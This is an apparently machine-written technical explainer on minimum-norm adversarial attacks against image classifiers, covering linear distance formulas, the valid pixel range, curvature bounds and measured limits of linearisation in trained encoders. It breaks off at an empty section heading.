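# Linear approximation and the valid pixel range in minimum-norm adversarial attacks

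## The smallest adversarial perturbation and two common simplifications

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, a change too faint for a person to notice can make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and produced an adversarial example for every image they tried. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change, or perturbation, that alters the classifier's decision. Researchers use the size of that perturbation as a measure of robustness. The larger it is, the more robust the classifier is at that image.

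Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is hard, so many attacks simplify the problem in two ways. They replace the network with a linear approximation, and they ignore the valid range of pixel values, from black to full brightness. With both simplifications, the problem can be solved in one line of algebra, but either one can make the solution wrong.

### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier receives an image $x$ as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, has $d = 3 \cdot 224 \cdot 224 = 150{,}528$ numbers. A "pixel change" in this literature usually means a change to one of these numbers, although a colour pixel has three. A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ from these numbers and picks the class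 with the largest score. These are the scores before the softmax, the last step of most networks, which converts scores into probabilities without changing their order.

If the classifier picks class $c$, its margin over a rival class $j$ is

$$m_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

The decision changes when one of these margins reaches zero, and the inputs where that happens form the decision boundary. Robustness depends on how large the margin is relative to how fast it falls as the pixels change. Margin size alone is not enough, because multiplying every score by ten makes each margin ten times as large without changing any decision. The margin's rate of change can be computed from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $\partial f_i / \partial x_k$ of every score with respect to every pixel. Subtracting row $j$ from row $c$ gives the gradient of the margin, $w_j = \nabla m_j(x)$.

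Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the $\ell_2$ norm is their Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measure distances on a scale from 0 to 1, so switching one value from black to white has size 1 rather than 255 in all three norms. The norms can differ greatly when many values change. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image moves by 1/255, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.004, the $\ell_2$ norm is 1.52 and the $\ell_1$ norm is about 590.

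An $\ell_2$ norm is hard to picture, partly because it grows with the number of pixels. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, therefore report sizes in gray levels. An 8-bit image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one gray level is a root-mean-square change of one step on that scale. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm $\eta$ is $255\,\eta/\sqrt{d}$ gray levels. One gray level is therefore an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.52$ for a 224 by 224 colour image, and 0.22 for the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, another standard test set. An $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 is a third of a gray level on the large image and 2.3 gray levels on the small one. Because the unit is an average, it doesn't show whether a change is concentrated in a few values. Changing a single value in the large image from 0 to 255 counts as only 0.66 gray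 levels.

### The problem in full

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem for a chosen target label $l$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{label}(x+\delta)=l, \qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

The last condition is the valid range, which the optimisation literature calls a box constraint. Later authors allow other norms and let any rival class win. In terms of margins, the version that Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use is

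$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{j\neq c} m_j(x+\delta)\le 0, \qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still states the problem this way, except that the new prediction must differ from the true label rather than from the classifier's original prediction. The two conditions are the same for a correctly classified image. For an image that the classifier already gets wrong, the distance to an error is zero but the distance to a changed prediction is not, so the average distance over a test set depends on the definition.

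Nobody has an efficient exact method for networks of practical size. Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the target label. They used a solver that keeps pixels in range, and searched for the weight at which the network predicted the target label. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, so that every local minimum was also a global minimum, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that the problem is NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier. Exact solvers exist for some kinds of network, but they require too much computation for large ones.

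### The linear solution without the pixel range

Near the image, calculus supplies a substitute for the margin:

$$m_j(x+\delta) \approx m_j(x) + w_j\cdot\delta .$$

The term $w_j\cdot\delta$ is the linear prediction of the change in the margin. If we use this prediction in place of the true change, ignore the valid pixel range, and consider one rival at a time (dropping the index $j$), the problem is to find the smallest $\delta$ with $w\cdot\delta=-m$. The size of this $\delta$ is the distance from a point to a flat surface.

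Hölder's inequality settles it. For any two vectors, $\lvert w\cdot\delta\rvert \le \lVert w\rVert_q\,\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ whenever $1/p+1/q=1$. The $q$-norm is called the dual of the $p$-norm: $\ell_2$ is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other. Since $\lvert w\cdot\delta\rvert$ has to equal $m$, no perturbation smaller than

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = \frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_q}$$

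can reach the boundary. This is a true minimum only if some perturbation attains it, and for each of the three norms one does.

| Norm to minimise | Dual norm | Distance | Minimising perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $m/\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ | $-m/w_k$ on the pixel $k$ with the largest $\lvert w_k\rvert$, zero elsewhere |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | $m/\lVert w\rVert_2$ | $-m\,w/\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ |
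| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $m/\lVert w\rVert_1$ | $-m\,\operatorname{sign}(w)/\lVert w\rVert_1$ |

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, works through the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ cases in full. The solutions differ because each norm measures the size of a perturbation differently. The $\ell_\infty$ norm depends only on the largest change, so every pixel may as well move by that amount. Under $\ell_1$, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm at any pixel, so all of it goes to the most sensitive pixel. The $\ell_2$ solution moves straight down the gradient, with each pixel changing in proportion to its influence.

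With several rival classes, we calculate the distance to each and take the smallest. The nearest rival may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class with margin 1 and gradient norm 2 is 0.5 away, while a class with margin 3 and gradient norm 10 is 0.3 away. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a widely used attack that applies this rule repeatedly.

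The linear view was first used in this field to explain why adversarial examples exist. Early speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce them. Take a linear score with $n$ inputs whose weights have average absolute size $a$, and move every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score rises by $\varepsilon a n$, which grows with the number of inputs, while the largest single change stays at $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ formula shows the same effect. With 150,528 pixel values and an average sensitivity of 0.01, $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is about 1,505, so a change of 0.0033 per value, less than one step of an 8-bit file, removes a margin of 5. This argument led to their fast gradient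 sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. The linear prediction only has to be roughly right to explain why adversarial examples exist, but it has to be more accurate if it is used to compute a distance.

### What each simplification can spoil

The linear approximation fails most visibly when the computed perturbation does not change the decision. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested the first step of DeepFool, which is the $\ell_2$ solution above plus a 2% overshoot, on four ImageNet classifiers. If the networks had followed the linear prediction, this step would have changed the label of every image, but it changed the label of only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the network.

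Dropping the range causes a different failure, in which the result may not be a valid image. Suppose a classifier is linear, and an image has three pixels with values (0.5, 0.8, 0.5), a margin of 2 and a margin gradient of (3, −4, 0). The $\ell_2$ formula gives the perturbation (−0.24, 0.32, 0), with norm 0.4, which raises the second pixel to 1.12. No image file can hold that value, but a network can still process it, so the code reports no error. Clipping the second pixel to 1 brings it back into range, but the margin then falls by only 1.52 of the required 2, and the classifier's decision doesn't change. The smallest perturbation within the range that reduces the margin to zero is (−0.4, 0.2, 0), with norm 0.447.

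Clipping a finished perturbation can also make attacks on real networks less successful. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how far an $\ell_1$ attack could change any one pixel. Attacks that respected the limit throughout the search kept up to 88 percentage points more of their success than attacks clipped only afterwards. This limit was tighter than the pixel range, so the figure does not measure the effect of clipping to the pixel range alone. The mechanism is the same, though, because clipping removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack compensate at other pixels. This is an obvious concern for $\ell_1$ attacks, which tend to concentrate their changes on a few pixels.

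Some users may want only $m/\lVert w\rVert_q$, as a quick robustness score, and not the perturbation. For a linear classifier, ignoring the valid pixel range makes this score either correct or too small (0.4 instead of 0.447 in the example), because removing a constraint cannot raise a minimum. The linear approximation can make the score too large or too small, because the margin may fall faster or slower away from the image than at it. In the experiments of *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), the first-order estimate was well below the distance to the boundary, except for points less than 0.01 from the boundary.

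The formula is therefore not a safe lower bound either, although it looks like one. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a real lower bound of nearly the same form. For any radius $R$, no perturbation smaller than

$$\min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{m_j(x)}{\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert_p\le R}\lVert\nabla m_j(y)\rVert_q}\right\}$$

changes the decision. The denominator holds the steepest gradient anywhere within $R$ of the image, where the quick formula has the gradient at the image alone. For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere and the bound is exact. For a deep network the maximum is very hard to compute, and Hein and Andriushchenko evaluated it only for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer.

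*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) proposes training a network to have a small Jacobian so that similar inputs produce similar outputs. But a smaller gradient at the image raises the linear estimate $m/\lVert w\rVert_q$ even if the boundary has not moved, so evidence that such a defence works has to come from perturbations tested on the network.

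### Upper bounds and fixed budgets

Suppose every pixel of $x+\delta$ lies in the valid range and the network, when run on $x+\delta$, outputs a different class. Then $\delta$ is a candidate in the full problem, so the true minimum is at most the norm of $\delta$. It may well be smaller, because the search may have missed a better candidate. Any successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum, whatever method produced it, while a failed attack gives no bound. Carlini and Wagner describe the two ways to evaluate robustness in these terms, as proving a lower bound or constructing attacks that demonstrate an upper bound.

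A weak attack returns perturbations that are too large, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum. The overestimate can be measured only where the exact minimum is known, which so far means on small networks. On such networks, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that Carlini and Wagner's attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of the proven minimum. This is encouraging for a strong attack, but it is weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger. The practical substitute for an exact answer is to run many attacks and keep the smallest working perturbation for each image, as Scionis and colleagues do. This gives a tighter upper bound but doesn't show how far it is from the true minimum.

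Many robustness evaluations use fixed-budget attacks, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) distinguish from minimum-norm attacks in *AttackBench*. A fixed-budget attack searches for any perturbation that causes an error and is no larger than a given size $\varepsilon$, such as 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Both kinds of attack must keep pixel values within the valid range. A fixed-budget attack shows whether it found an error for each image, and the share of test images that the classifier still gets right is its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, so a single run can be used to estimate robust accuracy at every $\varepsilon$ as the share of images with distances above $\varepsilon$.

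Under the linear approximation, and ignoring the valid pixel range, minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks solve the same problem. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can reduce the margin $m$ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q$, which equals $m$ exactly when $\varepsilon$ equals the distance $m/\lVert w\rVert_q$. On real networks, the choice of attack affects the conclusions, because one classifier can be more robust than another at a small budget but less robust at a larger one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ budget from the value used by a standard CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

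## Measuring how far the linear approximation holds

The linear solution uses the gradient at one point, the image, but the perturbation ends somewhere else. The size of the error depends on how much the gradient changes on the way. For a margin $m$ whose gradient at the image is $w$, the error of the linear prediction is exactly

$$m(x+\delta)-m(x)-w\cdot\delta=\int_0^1\bigl(\nabla m(x+t\delta)-w\bigr)\cdot\delta\;dt .$$

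A limit on how fast the gradient can change also limits the error of the linear approximation. Without one, the only way to find the error is to run the network on perturbed images and compare its outputs with the approximation.

### A bound on the error

Suppose the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that the gradients at two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. A fraction $t$ of the way along $\delta$, the gradient then differs from $w$ by at most $Lt\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. Putting this into the integral gives

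$$\bigl|\,m(x+\delta)-m(x)-w\cdot\delta\,\bigr|\le \frac{L}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 .$$

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use this bound to work out where a classifier's decision can change. They point out that $L$ only has to hold for pairs of points that include the image, so it can be smaller. The bound also works for other norms if the dual norm measures the change in the gradient.

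With a margin of 1, a gradient of norm 10 and $L=40$, the linear solution is a step of $1/10=0.1$ straight down the gradient. The error is at most $40\cdot 0.1^2/2=0.2$, a fifth of the margin. Under the linear approximation, this step brings the margin to zero, but the true margin may be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, so the decision may or may not have changed. The bound on the relative error is lower for smaller steps, because the error bound shrinks with the square of the step while the predicted change shrinks only in proportion to it. At half the step, the error is at most 0.05 and the predicted change is 0.5, so the error is at most 10% of the predicted change.

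The same bound limits the distance to the boundary with this rival class:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert_2^2+2Lm}-\lVert w\rVert_2}{L}\;\le\;\text{distance}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2-\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert_2^2-2Lm}}{L}.$$

In the example, the distance lies between 0.085 and 0.138, and both extremes are possible. A margin that follows $1-10t-20t^2$ along the step reaches zero at 0.085, and one that follows $1-10t+20t^2$ reaches zero at 0.138. The upper limit exists only if $2Lm\le\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, which means that the error bound at the linear step is at most a quarter of the margin. With a larger $L$, the margin could start rising before it reaches zero.

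$L$ is hard to find for a real network. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) computed limits on the curvature of small networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. With these limits, they could find the provably closest point on the decision boundary in 44% of cases for a two-layer network, but only 20% for a four-layer one. They note that deep networks trained without a penalty on curvature can have very large limits, which makes the guarantees weak.

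Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with such a penalty and proved that its robust accuracy lies between 47.16% and 49.74% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, which is 0.65 gray levels on these small images. Their formulation leaves out the valid pixel range, so the perturbations used to compute the upper figure may fall outside that range. The same architecture trained in the standard way had a certified accuracy of zero at that budget. The bound is therefore most useful for networks trained with such a penalty.

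### Why the bound does not cover ReLU networks

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs. Two inputs 0.001 apart on opposite sides of zero have slopes that differ by 1, which would require $L\ge 1000$. Inputs closer together would require a larger $L$, so no finite $L$ works. Singla and Feizi state that their curvature result does not hold for ReLU networks.

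Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, assume a Lipschitz gradient because ReLU and other modern activation functions are Lipschitz continuous. But Lipschitz continuity only limits how steep a network can be, while a Lipschitz gradient requires a limit on how abruptly its slope can change. The justification therefore works for smooth activations such as the sigmoid but fails for ReLU.

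ReLU networks are easier to deal with in one respect, because the network is exactly linear (plus a constant) and the error is zero as long as no unit switches between its two slopes. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that the distance formula $m/\lVert w\rVert_2$, minimised over the rivals, is exact if this linear region extends at least as far as the nearest boundary. They add that the region typically doesn't extend that far in practice.

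The linear prediction can remain useful outside the region, because switching one unit out of many thousands may change the gradient very little. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) reports that in networks with leaky ReLU, a ReLU variant with a small slope below zero, linearisation still gave accurate statistical predictions for relatively large perturbations after units had switched. The error that builds up across many switches needs to be measured.

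### A test by measurement

Szymkowiak and colleagues designed a test that needs no bound on the gradient. They apply it to image encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a classifier, the encoder is everything before the final layer, which computes each score as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the embedding and $J$ the encoder's Jacobian at the image. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of size $\eta$ in the unit direction $u$ moves the embedding by $\eta Ju$. The test compares this with the actual movement, $\Delta_\eta=\Phi(x+\eta u)-\Phi(x)$.

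1. Choose the directions. They can be random, or the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, or the single direction that a particular attack uses.

2. Compute the size ratio, which compares how far the embedding moves with how far it should move. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the chosen directions, it is

$$r_\eta=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta_\eta\rVert^2/\eta^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Ju\rVert^2}.$$

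3. Compute the mean cosine $c_\eta$, the average cosine of the angle between $\Delta_\eta$ and $Ju$. It is 1 if the embedding moves in exactly the predicted direction and 0 if it moves at right angles to it.

4. Set a tolerance $\epsilon$. The linear prediction passes at size $\eta$ if $r_\eta$ lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1/(1-\epsilon)$ and $c_\eta$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. At a tolerance of 10%, that means a size ratio from 0.90 to 1.11 and a mean cosine of at least 0.90.

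5. Increase $\eta$ until one of the two conditions fails. The smallest size at which this happens is the departure scale.

Both numbers are necessary, because an embedding can move by the right amount in the wrong direction. The size ratio uses squared lengths, so a 10% tolerance allows the length to be off by only about 5%. The cosine condition is much looser. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of 26 degrees, and a movement of the right length at that angle misses the predicted endpoint by 45% of its length. Since both numbers are averages, the linear approximation may fail before the departure scale in some directions.

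### Results for trained encoders

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured seven trained encoders on 1000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They used 17 perturbation sizes from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels, each about 1.8 times the one before, and interpolated between them. For the random case, they drew 1024 pairs of opposite directions per image. They checked the procedure on artificial encoders whose departure scales they could calculate, and the measured values were within 2% of the calculated ones for every image.

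The most sensitive direction in the table below is the leading singular vector of the Jacobian, along which a perturbation of fixed size should move the embedding farthest. All values are medians over the images, in gray levels.

| Encoder | Training | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | class labels | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less |
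| ConvNeXt-T | class labels | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | class labels | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | images alone | 0.15 | 0.74 | about 0.01 |
| CLIP | images and text | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less |

In every encoder except DINOv2, the median departure scale along random directions is smaller than the root-mean-square error from rounding a picture to 8-bit values, which is $1/\sqrt{12}\approx 0.29$ gray levels. If rounding errors behave like random noise, then for more than half of the images in these encoders, the Jacobian at the stored image poorly predicts the encoder's output on the unrounded picture.

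The linear prediction fails at even smaller perturbations along the most sensitive direction. According to the Jacobian, a perturbation in this direction should move the embedding roughly 130 to 220 times as far as one of the same size in a random direction. But in every encoder, the embeddings of at least 90% of the images depart from the prediction before the perturbation reaches 0.1 gray levels. In four of the seven encoders, the median image has already departed at the smallest size tested.

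The choice of photographs does not explain the result. For the three encoders trained on class labels, the medians at 10% tolerance stayed between 0.07 and 0.20 gray levels on two sets of unusual photographs and a set of computer-generated images. The linear approximation also does not hold much further for smoother perturbations. When Szymkowiak and colleagues restricted the random directions to one range of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad patches of light and dark to fine grain, the medians were between 0.07 and 0.40.

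### What happens beyond the departure scale

Beyond the departure scale, the pattern of error depends on the direction. Along random directions, the embedding at first moves farther than the Jacobian predicts. The median size ratio peaks at sizes between 0.66 and 3.7 gray levels, with peak values from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP. It falls back below 1 between 4 and 20 gray levels. By then the movement has little to do with the prediction, since the mean cosine drops below 0.5 before one gray level in six of the seven encoders.

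Szymkowiak and colleagues explain the rise and fall by following the embedding as the perturbation grows. In the four encoders where they measured this, the embedding speeds up, which pushes the size ratio above 1. But its path also keeps turning, so later movement partly cancels earlier movement, and the net distance eventually falls behind.

Along the most sensitive direction there is no rise, and from the start the embedding moves less than predicted. At about one gray level, the median squared distance is between 0.06% and 3.2% of the prediction, or about 2% to 18% in unsquared distance.

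The linear approximation makes the opposite error in directions where the Jacobian predicts no movement. ResNet-50 maps 150,528 pixel values to 2048 numbers, so at least 98.6% of the dimensions of its input space have no effect to first order. Yet for most images in the trained encoders, perturbations of around one gray level in these directions move the embedding as far as the Jacobian predicts for a random direction. An attack that uses only the gradient at the original image cannot find these effects.

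Gradient-based attacks usually produce less movement than the linear approximation predicts. The gradient of any function of the embedding combines the Jacobian's singular directions, with extra weight on the sensitive ones. The shortfall also appears in ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike those a network was trained on. Before scoring an image, ODIN changes every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels in the direction that should raise the logarithm of the network's top probability. On four ImageNet classifiers, the median rise was only 31% to 64% of the linear prediction, although the log probability moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images.

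Szymkowiak and colleagues did not clip their perturbed images to the valid pixel range, which should make little difference for small perturbations. Below about 0.2 gray levels, they expect only pixel values already at 0 or 1 to leave the range. Such values make up at most 0.03% of an image in half of the cases and under 0.5% in three quarters of them. Clipping would matter more for larger perturbations, such as those near the peak of the size ratio, but they did not measure how much. The short departure scales therefore come from the encoder's nonlinearity, but the figures for large perturbations describe inputs that may not be valid images.

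### Evidence that the linear prediction works

Earlier measurements on classifiers gave a more favourable picture. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, moved images along the gradient of the loss and asked when the top score would lose its lead. If moving a unit distance in this direction changes score $i$ at the rate $\Gamma_i$, the linear prediction is that class $j$ overtakes the top class at the perturbation size

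$$\hat\epsilon_j=\frac{f_1(x)-f_j(x)}{\Gamma_j-\Gamma_1},$$

where class 1 has the highest score. The smallest positive value over all rivals is the predicted size at which the decision changes.

For a single example, they plotted all the scores against the size of the perturbation. The real curves stayed close to the predicted straight lines at small sizes, and the top two scores crossed near the predicted point. They then compared the predicted and real perturbation sizes at this crossing for every image in the MNIST test set. The smaller the real size, the more tightly the predictions clustered around it. The linear prediction was most reliable for images close to the boundary, as one would expect from the remainder bound for a smooth network.

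Etmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on larger images. For 1000 validation images each from MNIST and ImageNet, the linear distance was highly correlated with the size of the perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack found. But they had trained their networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which they suspect made the ImageNet networks more linear. A high correlation also doesn't show that the linear distances are accurate. If every linear distance were half the true one, the correlation would be perfect and the images would still be ranked correctly by robustness.

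### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies using different networks and images, since MNIST digits are much simpler than ImageNet photographs. They also measured different quantities, and a linear prediction can be accurate for one quantity but not another.

A margin is a single weighted sum of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in the embedding, so the linear approximation can be accurate for the margin even when it is inaccurate for the embedding as a whole. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the Jacobian predicts a movement of (1, 0), and the actual movement is (0.95, 0.6). The size ratio is 1.12 and the cosine is 0.85, so the prediction fails on both measures at a 10% tolerance. But if the margin depends only on the first number, its change is 95% of what the Jacobian predicted. The approximation can also be accurate for the embedding and wrong for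 the margin. If the predicted movement is (1, 0.1) and the actual movement is (1, 0), the size ratio and cosine are both about 0.995, but a margin that depends only on the second number stays the same instead of changing by the predicted 0.1.

In Szymkowiak and colleagues' data, most first steps of DeepFool went past the embedding's departure scale, yet the median score difference still moved by 66% to 94% of its predicted change. A short departure scale is therefore a reason to test the linear prediction of the margin, but it does not show that the prediction is wrong.

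A decision boundary can be flat even when the margin is not linear. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) relies on the boundaries of state-of-the-art networks being approximately flat near an image. Flatness helps an attack pick the right direction, but it doesn't make the linear estimate of the distance accurate. For example, if the margin is $1-10t+20t^2$, where $t$ is the position along one fixed direction, measured from the image, then the nearest boundary is perfectly flat and 0.138 away, but the linear estimate is 0.1.

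The choice of tolerance matters because raising it from 10% to 50% multiplies the departure scales in the table by three to six. The right tolerance depends on the purpose. A distance that is 20% off may be acceptable for a rough robustness score, but if the decision must change, a margin that falls by 99% of the required amount is still a failure.

Direction has the largest effect on the embedding measurements, with departure scales at least four times as long along random directions as along the most sensitive one. The sign of a direction can also matter. For the earlier margin $1-10t+20t^2$, a step of 0.1 forward changes the margin by −0.8 instead of the predicted −1, and a step of 0.1 backward changes it by 1.2 instead of 1. The random-direction test averages the squared changes over both signs, which gives a size ratio of $(0.64+1.44)/2=1.04$ and passes easily. But an attack only steps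 forward, where the change is 20% smaller than the linear prediction. Szymkowiak and colleagues therefore used a single sign when they tested DeepFool.

### Testing your own network

The most informative test for an attack checks the linear approximation of the margin, rather than of the embedding, in the attack's direction and at its step size. For each image, it needs one gradient per rival class and a few extra runs of the network.

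1. Choose the rival class with the smallest linear distance $m_j/\lVert w_j\rVert_q$. If there are many classes, checking the ten or so with the highest scores is usually enough. The runner-up is often the right one: Cubuk and colleagues found that it was the first to overtake the top class in more than 95% of successful fast gradient sign attacks. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that the errors of adversarially trained networks spread over a somewhat broader set of classes, so for such networks it is worth testing several rivals.

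2. Take the perturbation $\delta$ that the attack would add in one step, with its actual sign and size, before any clipping. Leaving clipping out at this stage means that any error comes from the linear approximation and not from the pixel range.

3. Run the network on $x+\delta$ and compute the ratio of the real change in the margin to the predicted one:

$$q=\frac{m(x+\delta)-m(x)}{w\cdot\delta}.$$

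A value of 1 means the prediction is exact, and a value below 1 means the margin has fallen by less than predicted. If the step is the linear solution, the remaining margin is $(1-q)m$, so the decision between the two classes changes only if $q$ is at least 1. If the attack lengthens the linear solution by 2%, as DeepFool does, $q$ has to be at least 0.98.

4. Repeat the measurement with $\delta$ scaled down, for example at nine sizes from one hundredth of the step to the full step. A single size can mislead, because a ratio that has risen above 1 passes through 1 again on its way down. The first size at which $q$ leaves the tolerance is the margin's own departure scale. For the margin $1-10t+20t^2$, the ratio is 0.95 at a quarter of the step, 0.90 at half and 0.80 at the full step, so at a tolerance of 10% the departure scale is half the attack's step.

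5. Check that $q$ approaches 1 as the perturbation shrinks. If it doesn't, the cause may be a mistake in the code, such as a gradient taken with respect to rescaled pixels, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) left on. It may also be rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which swamps the difference between two nearly equal margins. Szymkowiak and colleagues discarded sizes at which they estimated that rounding made up 5% or more of the measured value in the random-direction test. Double precision allows smaller perturbations, and these can show whether the network really does depart from the prediction so early.

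6. Run the test on a few hundred images and report the spread of $q$ at the full step as well as the median. Images differ a good deal: for ResNet-50 along random directions, the middle half of the departure scales ran from 0.08 to 0.23 gray levels. A median close to 1 can hide a large group of images for which the attack's first step falls well short of the boundary.

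## What makes the linear approximation hold or fail

The test on a real network measures the linear approximation's error for each image but doesn't show what causes it. The error comes from changes in the gradient along the step, which depend on the network's units and on how training affects them.

### Activation regions

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as none of its units switches between on (slope 1) and off (slope 0). An activation region, or linear region, is a set of inputs that share one pattern of on and off units. Each unit contributes one linear inequality, so the region is a polyhedron. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) studied networks with three hidden layers of 1024 units each, which gives 3072 inequalities per region.

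If $z_u(x)$ is the input to unit $u$, including its bias, the distance from an image to the nearest face of its region is

$$\min_u \frac{\lvert z_u(x)\rvert}{\lVert\nabla z_u(x)\rVert_2}.$$

The linear distance formula, applied to every hidden unit instead of to the margin, gives the exact distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its linear region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in randomly initialised networks the average distance is at least a constant divided by the number of units. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST and measured the distance at 10,000 points. Throughout training, it stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units. For 3072 units, that range is 0.00013 to 0.00049, so almost any perturbation of practical size leaves the region.

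The regions are large in some directions, however. Zhang and Wu searched the region around each of 1000 MNIST test images for the point most favourable to each class. In their plain networks, the farthest of these points was on average 108 to 120 gray levels from the image. Some regions contained several classes. The average number of classes per region was 1.1 in a network trained with a large learning rate and 8.8 in one trained with a smaller rate, although both were about 98% accurate. This contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's suggestion that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same region differently. The large extent of the regions is little help to a minimum-norm attack, though, because the nearest decision boundary usually lies much closer than 100 gray levels, in another region.

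### Why leaving a region need not matter

When a unit switches on or off, the gradient changes only by that unit's contribution. In a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_k a_k\operatorname{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x)$, unit $k$ contributes $a_kw_k$ when it is on, and the gradient is the sum of these contributions. Suppose there are $N$ units, half of them on, and their contributions have similar lengths and unrelated directions. The length of the gradient is then proportional to $\sqrt{N/2}$, and $s$ switches change it by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. The relative change is about $\sqrt{2s/N}$, which is 14% if 1% of the units switch and 4.5% if 0.1% do.

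If the contributions of the switching units all point the same way, they add up to $s$ instead of $\sqrt{s}$. With 3072 units, the gradient would then change by 78% if 1% of them switched. Whether the linear approximation holds therefore depends less on the number of regions a perturbation crosses than on the share of units that switch and whether their contributions cancel.

Zhang and Wu checked how much the gradient changes between regions. They moved up to 0.9 gray levels from each test image in 100 random directions parallel to the decision boundaries, and compared the gradient of the margin between the top two classes there with the gradient at the image. The two were usually closely aligned. But an attack moves towards the boundaries, and their networks were shallow. They cite earlier work in which the similarity between gradients fell rapidly with depth, until the gradients resembled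 white noise.

### Random networks, where one step is enough

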